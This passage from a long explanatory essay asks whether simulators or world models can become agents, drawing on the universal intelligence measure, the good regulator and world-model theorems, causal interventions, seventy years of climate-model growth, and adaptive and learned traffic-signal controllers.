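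*V* is undefined for Solomonoff's predictor alone, because the formula needs a policy that returns actions and the predictor returns only probabilities for the next observation. Adding a rule for choosing actions gives it a score, which depends heavily on the rule. Suppose the predictor can predict what each action would lead to. Always taking the action with the highest expected total reward gives AIXI, while always taking the one with the lowest gives an agent that would do worse than one acting at random, although both use the same perfect predictor.

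A forecast can be treated as an action, but "output what you expect" is a rule for acting that earns reward only where the environment rewards correct guesses. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. A weather model rewarded for each accurate forecast would also have a score. In another example, resting at the foot of a playground slide earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down afterwards earns a larger one. A program could predict all three rewards perfectly and still lack a rule that would make it climb.

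*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes some recent models that jointly predict future observations and actions, which blurs the distinction between simulating a world and acting in it. Carrying out the predicted action would then serve as the missing rule for choosing actions. But such a model has to learn from data that includes actions, and weather records contain none.

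The measure is a definition, not a practical test, because nobody can compute *K* exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The measure also rests on the assumption that intelligence has to involve goals. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence without any goal would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. They also ask whether a library is intelligent because it holds so much knowledge, and answer that knowledge has to be usable for some purpose. Someone who equates intelligence with prediction would reject the assumption about goals, so the missing score does not refute the prediction version, though it shows where a defender has to add something.

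### The good regulator theorem

Perhaps a model of a system needs nothing added to control it, because modelling and controlling are the same thing. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem is usually cited for this idea. Their paper was titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and if that were literally true, any traffic controller that did its job well would contain a model of the traffic.

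Conant and Ashby considered a system, a regulator that responds to the system's state, and an outcome that depends on the state and the response. They called a regulator good if it minimized the outcome's entropy, a measure of unpredictability. They proved that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state, and they called this function from states to responses a model.

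The result is much weaker than the title suggests. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the function may be constant, giving the same response in every state. A pump that never switches off and keeps a cellar dry in all weather therefore counts as a good regulator and as a model of the weather. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) remarks that it takes some imagination to get the popular lesson from the actual theorem. The measure of success is also odd, because it rewards predictable outcomes, and a heating system that keeps a house permanently at freezing point makes the outcome perfectly predictable.

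John Wentworth repaired the good regulator theorem in 2021 by making the regulator's task harder. His regulator receives only partial evidence about the system and has to store a summary of it before learning which of many objectives applies. If the possible objectives are varied enough, the summary has to preserve everything the evidence reveals about the system, which amounts to a probability for each possible state. A regulator with one fixed objective, like the one in an ordinary traffic signal, can discard most of that information.

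### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result along the same lines. They showed that if an agent can pursue many different goals, some of which take many steps, anyone who can watch it choose between goals can work out how its environment behaves.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which one it is in. It also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that there are at least two actions. The agent must not choose at random. It must also be competent, meaning its chance of achieving any goal of up to *n* steps is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Here δ is the agent's failure rate, so δ = 0 describes a perfect agent.

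Suppose an agent runs a junction where extending the green light clears a long queue with probability 0.3. An examiner who doesn't know this figure offers the agent two ways to succeed:

- press a white button, then extend the green for 100 long queues and clear at most *k* of them;
- press a black button, then do the same and clear more than *k*.

The agent's first press shows which outcome it is aiming for. A competent agent presses black if *k* is 10, because more than 10 successes are almost certain, and white if *k* is 50. As the examiner raises *k* from 0, a perfect agent switches from black to white at about 30, and dividing that number by 100 gives the probability of success, 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and result produces a full table of how the environment responds to the agent. Richens and colleagues call this a world model.

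An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, and the theorem limits how far this can throw off the estimate:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here *P* is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and *P̂* is the examiner's estimate. A goal with 100 attempts has 201 steps, because each attempt counts as two and the button as one. With δ = 0.1, the estimate of 0.3 can be wrong by at most 0.05. For a very poor agent, with δ = 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.15, but 900 attempts would bring it back to 0.05. An agent that can manage very long goals must therefore contain accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails.

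The bound allows large relative errors about rare events. If extending the green light causes a collision one time in 1,000, the bound with the same 100 attempts and δ = 0.1 permits an error of 0.003, three times the true probability. The agent could treat collisions as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard of competence.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

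Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent only pursues goals that its very next action must achieve, its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method of questioning would do better. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, so it makes the same choice whether the odds are 90% against 10% or 51% against 49%. An agent that follows the rule "give green to the longer queue" is short-sighted in this way, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to have a world model.

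Richens and colleagues show that the agent "contains" a model in the weak sense that its choices encode one. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan. The encoding is still real, unlike the history in the holes of the Swiss cheese, because one fixed procedure recovers the model from every agent that meets the assumptions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the full state, provided that δ is below one half. He also showed that far fewer goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. The extension to hidden states applies to goals about the true state of the environment, which an agent might achieve without ever finding out that it has done so. If the goals concern only what the agent observes,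 the agent can perform perfectly without knowing the world behind its observations. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

### Why the theorems do not turn models into agents

*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites this proof to show that general agents need world models. The claim about large simulations depends on the reverse, that a good enough world model will become a general agent. Neither this theorem nor Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem supports that.

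Richens and colleagues explain their result in terms of a model, a goal and a policy. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from a model and the agent's policy. The new theorem derives a model from a policy and a goal. A simulator supplies only the model, which is compatible with any goal, so finding a policy also requires specifying a goal.

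A large model might still become an agent in another way, such as by training on records of what agents do. These theorems don't rule that out, but they aren't evidence for it.

These results also only partly support the component version, in which the world model is the hard part and the rest is a modest addition. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate world model. It may be much harder, in which case the rest would be more than a modest addition.

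### A warning sign and congestion

Choosing actions requires knowing what would happen as a result of them, and a model that has only watched the world may not contain that information, however much it has watched. Suppose that a motorway has an electronic sign that warns of congestion. Over many hours of records, the sign is on half the time and the road is congested half the time. When either is present, the other is present in 80% of cases. In every 100 hours, the records look like this:

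| | Congestion | No congestion |
|---|---|---|
| Sign on | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Sign off | 10 hours | 40 hours |

Two mechanisms could produce this table. In the first, the sign causes congestion, perhaps because drivers brake to read it. The road is then congested 80% of the time when the sign is on and 20% of the time when it is off. In the second, congestion causes the sign to turn on. A detector in the road switches the sign on in 80% of congested hours and, by mistake, in 20% of clear ones.

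Now suppose an operator switches the sign on and leaves it on. Under the first mechanism, congestion rises to 80%. Under the second, it stays at 50%, because the sign has no effect on the traffic. Causal researchers write the two quantities differently:

P(congestion | sign on) = 80% under both mechanisms

P(congestion | do(sign on)) = 80% under the first and 50% under the second

The "do" marks an intervention, which here means an operator setting the sign. A model trained on the table can learn the first quantity perfectly and still be wrong about the second. Ten thousand times as many hours of the same kind of data would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't help the model choose between the mechanisms. Solomonoff's predictor would have the same problem, because programs for both mechanisms would fit the data equally well and their weights would depend only on their lengths.

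Hutter notes a related gap in AIXI. Its predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, but to choose well it also needs accurate predictions for the actions it doesn't take.

Real records would often contain more clues than the table, such as the time of each change. If congestion always begins a few minutes before the sign comes on, the sign is unlikely to be the cause. But if an operator switches the sign on when a forecast predicts congestion, the sign will come on first even though it doesn't cause the congestion. A published forecast can also change the traffic it describes. Confusing correlation with causation is less of a problem for physics-based models than for learned simulators, because their equations incorporate what scientists have learned from experiments.

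Richens and Everitt study an agent that must keep making good decisions after its environment changes, and is told what each change was. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment, and who cannot experiment on them. They prove that if an agent makes the best possible decisions under a large enough set of such changes, an observer can use those decisions to reconstruct the network of causes that affect the agent's success. If the decisions fall slightly short of the best, the reconstruction is slightly wrong, and while this error is small, it grows in proportion to the shortfall.

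Richens and Everitt again look for the point at which the agent's best decision switches, this time by mixing interventions in varying proportions. Their proof assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that matter to it, so the result applies better to diagnosis and forecasting than to driving. The proof also requires an agent that copes with changes to every relevant variable, which is a demanding standard. Richens and Everitt expect that less adaptable agents would still have to learn some of the causes.

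The later theorem does not require this causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can handle every new goal in an unchanged environment without knowing which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other. It needs that knowledge once the environment changes. A model could therefore support a wide range of tasks on the roads it was trained on but fail when engineers rewire the sign.

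### The best reply

A defender can accept all this and reply that developers need not rely on passive data. If engineers switch the sign on at random for 100 hours, they should see about 80 congested hours under the first mechanism and about 50 under the second. Chance would rarely move either figure by more than 10, so this modest experiment would distinguish the two mechanisms, which no amount of passive observation could do. Larger datasets also tend to be more varied, and may include faulty signs, cities with different rules, and the results of other people's experiments. Richens and Everitt confirm that data from a changed environment can reveal the direction of a cause. If changing one variable alters how often another occurs, the first must influence the second.

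The other half of the reply is that a simulator doesn't have to become an agent itself, because a fairly simple program could search it for plans. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decisions for any objective that depends on the modelled variables, and that a slightly inaccurate model makes the decisions only slightly worse. Richens and colleagues also say that an accurate world model can yield good policies for any well-defined objective without further data. Engineers already build systems that plan with learned models, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* tries both keeping the model separate from the agent and combining the two.

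This is a strong reply, and it makes the component version the most defensible of those that start from a simulator. But it requires someone to supply the objective, and the model has to include the actions and consequences that matter to the task. The search can also take a lot of computation. A junction with 4 possible light settings has about a trillion sequences of 20 settings, so a planner that tried them all would need about a trillion simulator runs to plan 20 changes. Practical planners have to skip nearly all of those sequences, so they need some way of judging in advance which ones are worth simulating.

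## What physics-based climate models gained from growing

Climate models provide the longest record of what happens in practice when people keep enlarging a simulator, a question that theorems about prediction leave open. Their builders have been refining them since the 1950s. If complexity alone produced intelligence, these models would be a good place to look for early signs of it.

### One step of a climate model

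A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns of air and each column into layers. The columns are typically 50 to 100 kilometres across, according to Caltech's *Artificial Intelligence is Key to Better Climate Models, Say Researchers*. ICON, a model that German and Swiss institutions develop together, also runs on finer grids. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with columns 10 kilometres across. It has about 5 million columns of 90 layers each, and each layer of a column is a cell that stores values such as the temperature, wind and moisture of its air. The program updates all these values in steps of 75 simulated seconds.

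One part of each step works out how the air moves. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, list the equations: those of fluid flow on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass and energy, and the law that relates a gas's pressure to its density and temperature. Suppose a wind of 10 metres per second blows into a cell from a neighbour that is 2 °C cooler. A simple version of the calculation is:

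cooling = (wind speed × time step ÷ cell width) × temperature difference

In 75 seconds the wind carries air 750 metres, or 7.5% of the way across the cell, so the cell cools by 0.15 °C. With a time step of 20 minutes, the air would travel 12 kilometres and the formula would cool the cell by 2.4 °C, making it colder than the air blowing in. Such errors grow with each step until the calculation breaks down, so finer grids need shorter time steps.

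The program also adds the effects of processes that the grid cannot represent, such as turbulence, condensation and most clouds. This is the job of the parameterisations. A cell with an average relative humidity of 90% would have no cloud if its moisture were spread evenly. In a real block of air that size, some patches are damper than the average and do contain cloud. One simple kind of formula estimates the cloudy share:

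cloud cover = 1 − √((1 − *h*) ÷ (1 − *h*₀))

Here *h* is the average humidity as a fraction, and *h*₀ is the humidity at which the first clouds appear. The formula gives 29% cloud cover if *h*₀ is 0.8 and 37% if it is 0.75. The equations of motion do not determine *h*₀, so modellers choose a value that makes the results fit observations.

The atmosphere also exchanges heat and water with the surface below. In ICON, this exchange happens at every atmospheric step over land. The ocean changes more slowly and has its own program with a longer time step, and the two programs exchange energy, water and carbon every 10 simulated minutes. Simulating a century takes about 42 million steps of 75 seconds.

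A climate projection runs on without correction, because nobody has observations of 2080. A weather forecast has to start from today's atmosphere, so forecasters correct the model with new measurements, a procedure called data assimilation. Suppose the last forecast gives 14 °C for some place, with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer there reads 12 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C. The best estimate weights each figure by one over the square of its error:

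(14 × ¼ + 12 × 1) ÷ (¼ + 1) = 12.4 °C

The real calculation covers the whole globe at once and looks for a recent history of the atmosphere that fits both the measurements and the model's equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading systems. ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the centre receives 800 million observations a day and that its physics-based model uses 60 million of them. In 2015 the model used around 10 million a day.

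These measurements correct the state but do not change *f*. More data therefore affects a weather model differently from a language model, whose training data shape the rule itself.

### Seventy years of growth

Before computers, forecasters searched libraries of old weather maps for one that resembled the current weather and looked up what had happened next. According to *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (Balaji, 2020), a group at Princeton around John von Neumann and Jule Charney computed the first numerical forecasts in 1950, using drastically simplified equations, and within about a decade such models were beating the human forecasters. Other researchers soon ran similar models for long periods to study climate, and joined them to models of the ocean.

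Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* recounts how climate models have since gone from grid cells thousands of kilometres wide to hundreds, and in one case to three kilometres. The models have also gained sea ice, soil, vegetation, chemistry and the carbon cycle, all written by people. The finest version of ICON tracks 19 biological and chemical quantities in seawater and up to 11 types of plant on land. In May 2026 ECMWF gave its forecasting model a new description of sea ice, including the meltwater ponds on top of it, and new formulas for glaciers and for snow lying on the ice.

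More computing power made much of this possible. Bauer and colleagues estimate that computing power rose about tenfold every five years from the 1980s, and found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) reports the same rate over a longer period, with a one-week forecast in 2020 about as good as a three-day forecast in 1980.

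Forecasts have kept improving. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that the share of ECMWF's temperature forecasts with errors above 5 °C on their measure fell from about 7% to 3% in 20 years. Three-day forecasts of a tropical cyclone's position are now off by slightly under 150 kilometres on average.

The two rates that Bauer and colleagues give imply about a hundred times more computing for each extra day of useful forecast. Even that overstates what computing alone contributed. Bauer and colleagues say that better models, observations and assimilation methods depend on one another, which makes their separate contributions hard to measure.

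ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade improved the centre's ensemble forecasts of the upper air more than any other single upgrade since 2011, yet the forecast model's atmospheric grid stayed at 9 kilometres. Haiden and colleagues credit the gains near the ground to several changes, including the use of temperature readings from weather stations, a better treatment of land surfaces and a new way of representing the model's uncertainty. The upgrade did use finer grids for ocean waves and for estimating the uncertainty of the starting state.

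No amount of growth will remove the limit on how far ahead a model can forecast the weather. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is useless. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at about one to two weeks for dangerous weather and about a month for large-scale patterns.

### The price of detail

Halving the width of the columns gives four times as many columns. It also requires time steps half as long, so the program has to take twice as many. The cost rises by a factor of eight, and in general it rises with the cube of the refinement:

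| Change in column width | Columns | Time steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km to 50 km | × 4 | × 2 | × 8 |
| 100 km to 10 km | × 100 | × 10 | × 1,000 |
| 100 km to 1 km | × 10,000 | × 100 | × 1 million |
| 1 km to 1 m | × 1 million | × 1,000 | × 1 billion |

ICON follows the cube rule closely. Refining its grid from 10 kilometres to 1.25 made its columns eight times narrower, so it needed about 64 times as many, and the time step fell from 75 seconds to 10. Together, these changes multiplied the work by about 480, compared with 512 under the rule. The table assumes that the number of layers stays the same, but a one-metre grid would also need far thinner layers, so the figure of a billion in the last row is too low.

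Destination Earth, the European Union's digital twin, shows what grid sizes and time spans can be simulated regularly. Its climate twin uses three models with grids of 5 to 10 kilometres and simulates several decades starting in 1990, according to DKRZ's *ClimateDT for Destination Earth*. A separate twin for extreme weather covers the globe at 4.4 kilometres for four days ahead. ECMWF's *What is the Extremes DT?* also describes a regional version that covers parts of Europe at 500 to 750 metres for two days ahead.

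By the cube rule, a 4.4-kilometre forecast needs between eight and nine times as much computing as ECMWF's 9-kilometre one. Haiden and colleagues found that the finer forecast's errors in temperature and wind near the ground are a few percent smaller, which is a real improvement but a small one for that much extra computing.

Researchers have run models at finer resolutions for short periods. Klocke and colleagues ran ICON at 1.25 kilometres with its ocean, land, vegetation and carbon cycle, in tests covering three simulated hours. They also mention a Japanese atmosphere model, NICAM, that ran at 0.22 kilometres on half of one of the world's largest supercomputers.

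Even these models leave out most of the air's movement. Atmospheric eddies range from about 10,000 kilometres to a millimetre across. DeWitt (2026), in *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics*, calculates that a single cell 3 kilometres wide and 200 metres deep contains about a billion billion eddies of the smallest size, and a parameterisation has to represent them all. DeWitt argues for a rival method that avoids the equations of fluid flow, but the calculation holds whether or not that method works.

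Low clouds over the oceans strongly affect climate, but simulating them is also out of reach. The climate scientist Tapio Schneider told Quanta that simulating them across the globe would take about 100 billion times today's computing power. At the old pace of tenfold growth every five years, reaching that level would take 55 years.

Balaji doubts that the old pace will return. For decades, engineers could shrink transistors and make them switch faster without using more power per unit of area. Transistors are now about 30 atoms across, and new chips do more arithmetic in parallel instead of doing each operation faster. Balaji concluded in 2020 that modellers could not go on adding detail as before.

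Klocke and colleagues have since shown that this was partly too pessimistic. On 20,480 of the new chips, ICON at 1.25 kilometres simulated about 146 days of climate per day, which many in the field had thought impossible for such a complete model. But climate scientists have to run a model many times to compare possible futures, and Balaji estimates that a typical set of experiments totals around 10,000 simulated years. At ICON's speed, such a set would occupy most of a leading supercomputer for nearly 70 years.

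### What the extra detail left unsolved

In 1979 a committee under Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 3 °C, give or take 1.5. Sousounis (2020) notes that this range stayed largely unchanged for 40 years. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity* gives the same range, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, for the 2014 report of the United Nations climate panel (IPCC). In 2021 the IPCC combined several lines of evidence, such as measured warming and records of ancient climates, to narrow the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C.

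The models' estimates of climate sensitivity did not converge. *The latest global climate models present challenges for generating climate projections*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, an Australian research centre, compares the newest generation with an independent review that put the likely range at 2.6 to 3.9 °C. It counts 17 models above that range and five below it, in strong contrast to the previous generation, especially at the high end. *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026) notes that several of the newest models give more than 5 °C.

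Clouds are the main reason. According to Quanta Magazine, more than half of the variation between climate predictions comes from how the models represent clouds. The cloud physicist George Matheou says in the magazine that an error of 2 or 3% in cloud cover changes the predicted warming by several degrees. In the simple formula above, lowering *h*₀ from 0.8 to 0.75 changed one cell's cloud cover by 8 percentage points.

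Modellers tune numbers like *h*₀, adjusting them until the whole model behaves realistically. This makes a good match with the past weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Balaji cites work in which researchers tuned a model to reproduce 20th-century temperatures better or worse while keeping every setting within the range that cloud observations allow. Two models can therefore match the record equally well but predict different futures.

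Other errors have persisted despite tuning and growth. A belt of heavy rain circles the Earth near the equator, and many models produce a second belt that is much stronger than the real one. Balaji writes that this fault has remained through many generations of models. Some researchers think only a grid fine enough to simulate tropical storms directly will remove it. They may be right, but Bauer and colleagues caution that some currents of rising air inside such storms could be too narrow even for a 1-kilometre grid.

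The idea that models get closer to reality as they grow fits weather forecasting much better than climate projection. Forecasters can check their results against the weather every day. Nobody can check a projection for the end of the century in time to correct it, so extra detail can make a climate model more elaborate without making it more accurate.

### More of the same subject

As physics-based climate models grew, they began to reproduce some features that nobody had written into the code. No formula in ECMWF's model describes the eye of a hurricane, but its 4.4-kilometre forecasts for August 2023 reproduced the eye of Hurricane Franklin. Fine grids also let researchers simulate interventions that nobody has observed. In one experiment that Klocke and colleagues cite, removing the Amazon forest from a global model changed the region's rainfall less than expected. Within their subject,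 physics-based models can go well beyond past records because the equations of fluid flow also hold for storms that have never happened.

All of these new abilities are within the physical system that the model simulates. ICON shows why, since its 10-kilometre and 1.25-kilometre versions differ only in their horizontal grids and time steps. The finer one applies the same *f* to about 790 billion numbers instead of 12 billion. After Klocke and colleagues removed the instructions for particular types of chip, the code that computes the air's motion was only about 1,400 lines long.

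Klocke and colleagues calculate that storing ICON's state takes about 8 terabytes. This is more than the largest announced AI models with a trillion parameters, and some 700 times the top of the range that Hillis gave for an intelligent machine. This size does not make ICON a strong candidate for intelligence. Nearly all of its stored numbers belong to the state and record what the air, sea and land are doing at one moment, whereas those in a trained AI model are part of *f* and determine what the program can do.

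Climate models became enormously more complex over seventy years, and the result was better forecasts and a more complete representation of the Earth, which counts against the complexity version. This evidence is limited, because nobody tested the models on language or planning, and nobody could have, since they output quantities such as temperature and rainfall. A program with a fixed rule would not be expected to develop other abilities. A defender who says that the threshold lies at greater complexity would have to explain how adding columns to the grid could change the rule.

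The record is much weaker evidence about systems that learn. Some physics-based models already include a little learning. Schneider's group, the Climate Modeling Alliance, used more than 8,000 detailed simulations of small patches of cloud to train an algorithm that sets the cloud parameters of its global model. People still chose the model's formulas, and the algorithm only filled in their numbers. Weather models trained on past data go much further, because training produces the whole of the rule *f*, so growth can change the rule as well as the state. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the errors of its own learned model are 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics-based one for most variables.

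## How traffic controllers decide, and how far their skill carries over

Unlike a climate model, a traffic controller has an objective, such as keeping queues short, and can pursue it by changing the lights to stop or release cars. If size and real data could turn a program into an agent, a traffic controller would be closer to becoming one than a climate model would.

### Fixed plans and adaptive systems

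A phase is a set of movements that get a green light together, such as traffic going straight in both directions along one road. Under fixed timing, engineers set the length and order of the phases in advance, often with separate plans for rush hours. This is simple and dependable, but the lights can't respond if a concert ends early. Actuated signals add detectors and extend a green light while cars keep arriving.

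Adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS, both long established, adjust the signal timing of many junctions together. They collect detector readings from across a network, work out new coordinated timings and send them to the junctions (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*). Such centralised systems need more communication and computation as the network grows, and a central failure can disrupt coordination over a wide area.

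Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, uses a separate computer at each junction instead of a central controller. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes how each computer plans up to two minutes ahead. It groups approaching cars into clusters and searches for the order of letting them through that minimises total delay. It can revise this schedule every second. It also sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the cars it will release, so that their schedules can include traffic their own detectors have not yet picked up.

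Trying every schedule would take too long, so when two partial schedules have served the same clusters and ended on the same phase, Surtrac keeps only the one with less delay. Ten clusters on each of two roads can be served in 184,756 different orders, but by Smith and colleagues' formula the search takes at most 484 steps.

Surtrac is a small working example of the component version because it joins a planner to a model of approaching traffic. People designed its shortcut around features of junctions, such as the fixed order of cars in a lane. The same method might help with other queues but would not help with planning in general.

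### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control makes no forecast at all. The method comes from radio networks, where it decides which links should carry data, and two groups of researchers adapted it to traffic in 2012 and 2013. At each step, the controller calculates a pressure for every phase:

pressure = Σ (vehicles waiting − vehicles downstream) × flow rate, summed over the movements that the phase serves

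"Vehicles waiting" is the queue for one movement, such as a left turn. "Vehicles downstream" is the average of the queues on the road those vehicles would enter, weighted by the share of drivers who will join each queue. The flow rate is the number of vehicles that can pass in one time step of green. The phase with the highest pressure gets the green light.

Suppose two phases have equal flow rates, so that the rates don't affect the choice. The first phase has 12 cars waiting and 4 downstream, so its pressure is 8. The second has 9 waiting and none downstream, so its pressure is 9 and it goes green despite its shorter queue. Giving green to the longer queue would have sent more cars towards the road that already had 4 on it.

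Pravin Varaiya proved in 2013 that max-pressure keeps average queues within a finite limit whenever demand is low enough for some method of control to do so with capacity to spare. Let |*X*| be the overall size of the queues, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. The proof shows that, for some positive constants *k* and ε,

expected change in |*X*|² over one step ≤ *k* − ε|*X*|

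When |*X*| exceeds *k*/ε, the right-hand side is negative and |*X*|² tends to shrink, so the long-run average of |*X*| cannot exceed *k*/ε.

The proof assumes a simplified road network in which queues take up no space, cars reach the next queue instantly, every turning movement has its own queue, and the share of drivers making each turn never changes. On real roads, a full street blocks the junction behind it. Researchers have since devised versions that allow for limited space and proved similar guarantees for some of them.

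This simplified network is a simulator, with a rule for moving cars between queues, but it appears only in the proof. The controller needs just the current queues, flow rates and turning shares. So controlling traffic well is not evidence that a controller can predict it, contrary to the popular reading of the good regulator theorem.

If engineers want the lights to serve a different purpose, they have to rewrite the formula. One version that Al Asif and colleagues describe multiplies the pressure of each movement by the average number of people in the waiting vehicles. Suppose the 12 vehicles in the example are 11 cars with one person each and a bus with 37 people. The average is 4 people per vehicle, so the pressure rises from 8 to 32. If the 9 cars on the other road carry one person each, their pressure stays at 9, and the road with the bus gets the green light first. Other versions count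 pedestrians or cyclists, but Al Asif and colleagues report that studies so far have added only one such group at a time.

### Controllers that learn

A controller trained by reinforcement learning observes the queues and neighbouring signals, picks a phase and receives a reward for reducing delay. Researchers normally train it in a simulator, since trial and error on real roads would cause jams. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that these controllers perform well in simulation but are rarely deployed, because they transfer poorly between cities, make decisions that engineers cannot interpret, and fail during unusual incidents.

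Zou and colleagues built their own controller, Traffic-R1, from a general language model with 3 billion parameters. It receives a written description of the queues, writes out its reasoning and chooses a signal phase. They trained it first on 3,000 traffic situations for which human experts had approved an action, and then by trial and error on a simulated grid of 16 junctions.

In use, Traffic-R1 can also receive reports of incidents, such as a crash or a marathon, which Zou and colleagues left out of its training inputs. Any ability to interpret these reports probably comes from the original language model's training text, because the simulated traffic contained no marathons.

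Yuan, Lai and Liu (2026), in *CoLLMLight*, object that most language-model controllers treat each junction separately, and propose one in which junctions cooperate. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) argues against giving a language model direct control, because signal control is critical to safety and leaves little time for decisions. In its design, a conventional or learned controller can propose the signal changes. The language model recommends adjustments and explains them to human operators, and a safety filter blocks unsuitable actions.

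### Results on real roads

Smith and colleagues tested Surtrac in 2012 at nine junctions in the East Liberty neighbourhood of Pittsburgh. They recorded drives along the 12 busiest routes at four times of day, in March under the old signals and in June under Surtrac. Average travel time fell by 26% and waiting time by 41%. Travel time fell most at midday, by 33%, when the old signals had no coordinated plan. In each of the other periods, four of the 12 routes performed worse in some respect.

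These are large improvements, but Surtrac's developers ran the test and made only 13 rounds of drives under each system. They also tested the two systems in different months, so other changes could have affected the results, although traffic was about 5% heavier in June, which should have made Surtrac's task harder. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Surtrac later expanded to 50 junctions.

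Google's Green Light advises engineers instead of controlling signals. It uses anonymised movement data from phones to infer a junction's current timing, then suggests small changes, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former chief of streets, says in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that the city made changes at more than a quarter of its 900 signalled junctions, and that delay at those junctions fell by 13% on average.

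Engineers later reversed the changes at about a third of the locations because traffic had not improved or there were other drawbacks. Franklin-Hodge does not say whether the 13% includes those locations, and the measurements came from Green Light itself. Google reported in *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) that the system was in use in 18 cities.

Max-pressure has less evidence from real roads. Al Asif and colleagues describe a field trial in which a version based on travel times cut travel times by 4% compared with optimised fixed timing. A related method generally reduced delays at seven junctions in India and Indonesia. Nobody in the United States had tried max-pressure on actual signals when Minnesota's transport department published *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024).

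Traffic-R1 had a six-week trial at ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city, alternating weekly with control by human operators. This is a better design than comparing two different seasons. During weekday evening peaks, the average queue was 9.3% shorter under Traffic-R1 and the longest queue was 4.4% shorter. However, three weeks of each is a short trial, and Zou and colleagues give no margin of error. For routine traffic, Traffic-R1 also relied on a separate program to forecast the next day's flow, and human experts had to approve the timing plan that Traffic-R1 drew up from the forecast.

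### Moving to another city

Max-pressure is easy to move to a new junction. Engineers enter the layout, flow rates and turning shares, and the formula stays the same. A learned controller depends on its training, and *DGLight* (2026) reports that such controllers often do worse in a different city or in unfamiliar conditions.

Reliable figures for this loss are hard to find. In a comparison by Zou and colleagues, five reinforcement-learning controllers did much worse when trained elsewhere and then moved than when trained on the test traffic. But in 49 of the 50 pairs of scores, the scores differ by an exact whole number, as with travel times of 347.31 and 247.31. Separate simulation runs would be extremely unlikely to produce this pattern, so the comparison is unusable as evidence, and the results of the street trial need independent confirmation.

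Even a sound test of transfer may cover less than its description suggests. *ProcessLight* (2026) trains a language model on one synthetic grid and then tests it, without retraining, on five traffic datasets from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. The amount of traffic changes a great deal. The training grid receives between 612 and 735 vehicles every five minutes, while one of the Hangzhou datasets ranges from 202 to 1,145. But every junction has the same four phases with 15 seconds of green, and the cars follow the same simulator's rules. Success would be useful evidence that a controller can cope with new traffic levels, but it would not show that the controller can cope with a real city.

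In *The Rise of AI-Driven Simulators*, Foster, Parkes and Zheng (2020) asked how to know whether a policy learned in simulation will work in the real world. A traffic simulation can mislead in either direction. The max-pressure method that cut real travel times by 4% had lengthened them in the same researchers' simulations. In Minnesota, by contrast, simulations of max-pressure at seven junctions showed delays falling by as much as 50%, according to the Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota study on how to get more cars*. The two studies used different roads and measures, so the difference between 4% and 50% does not measure the gap between simulation and reality.

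Real junctions also have problems that a simulator may leave out. Some of the possible improvements Green Light found in Boston turned out to reflect broken detectors or wrongly configured signals. Green Light also sometimes inferred the wrong signal phases at complicated junctions. Boston's standards give pedestrians at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot road, however many cars are waiting.

### A larger problem of the same kind

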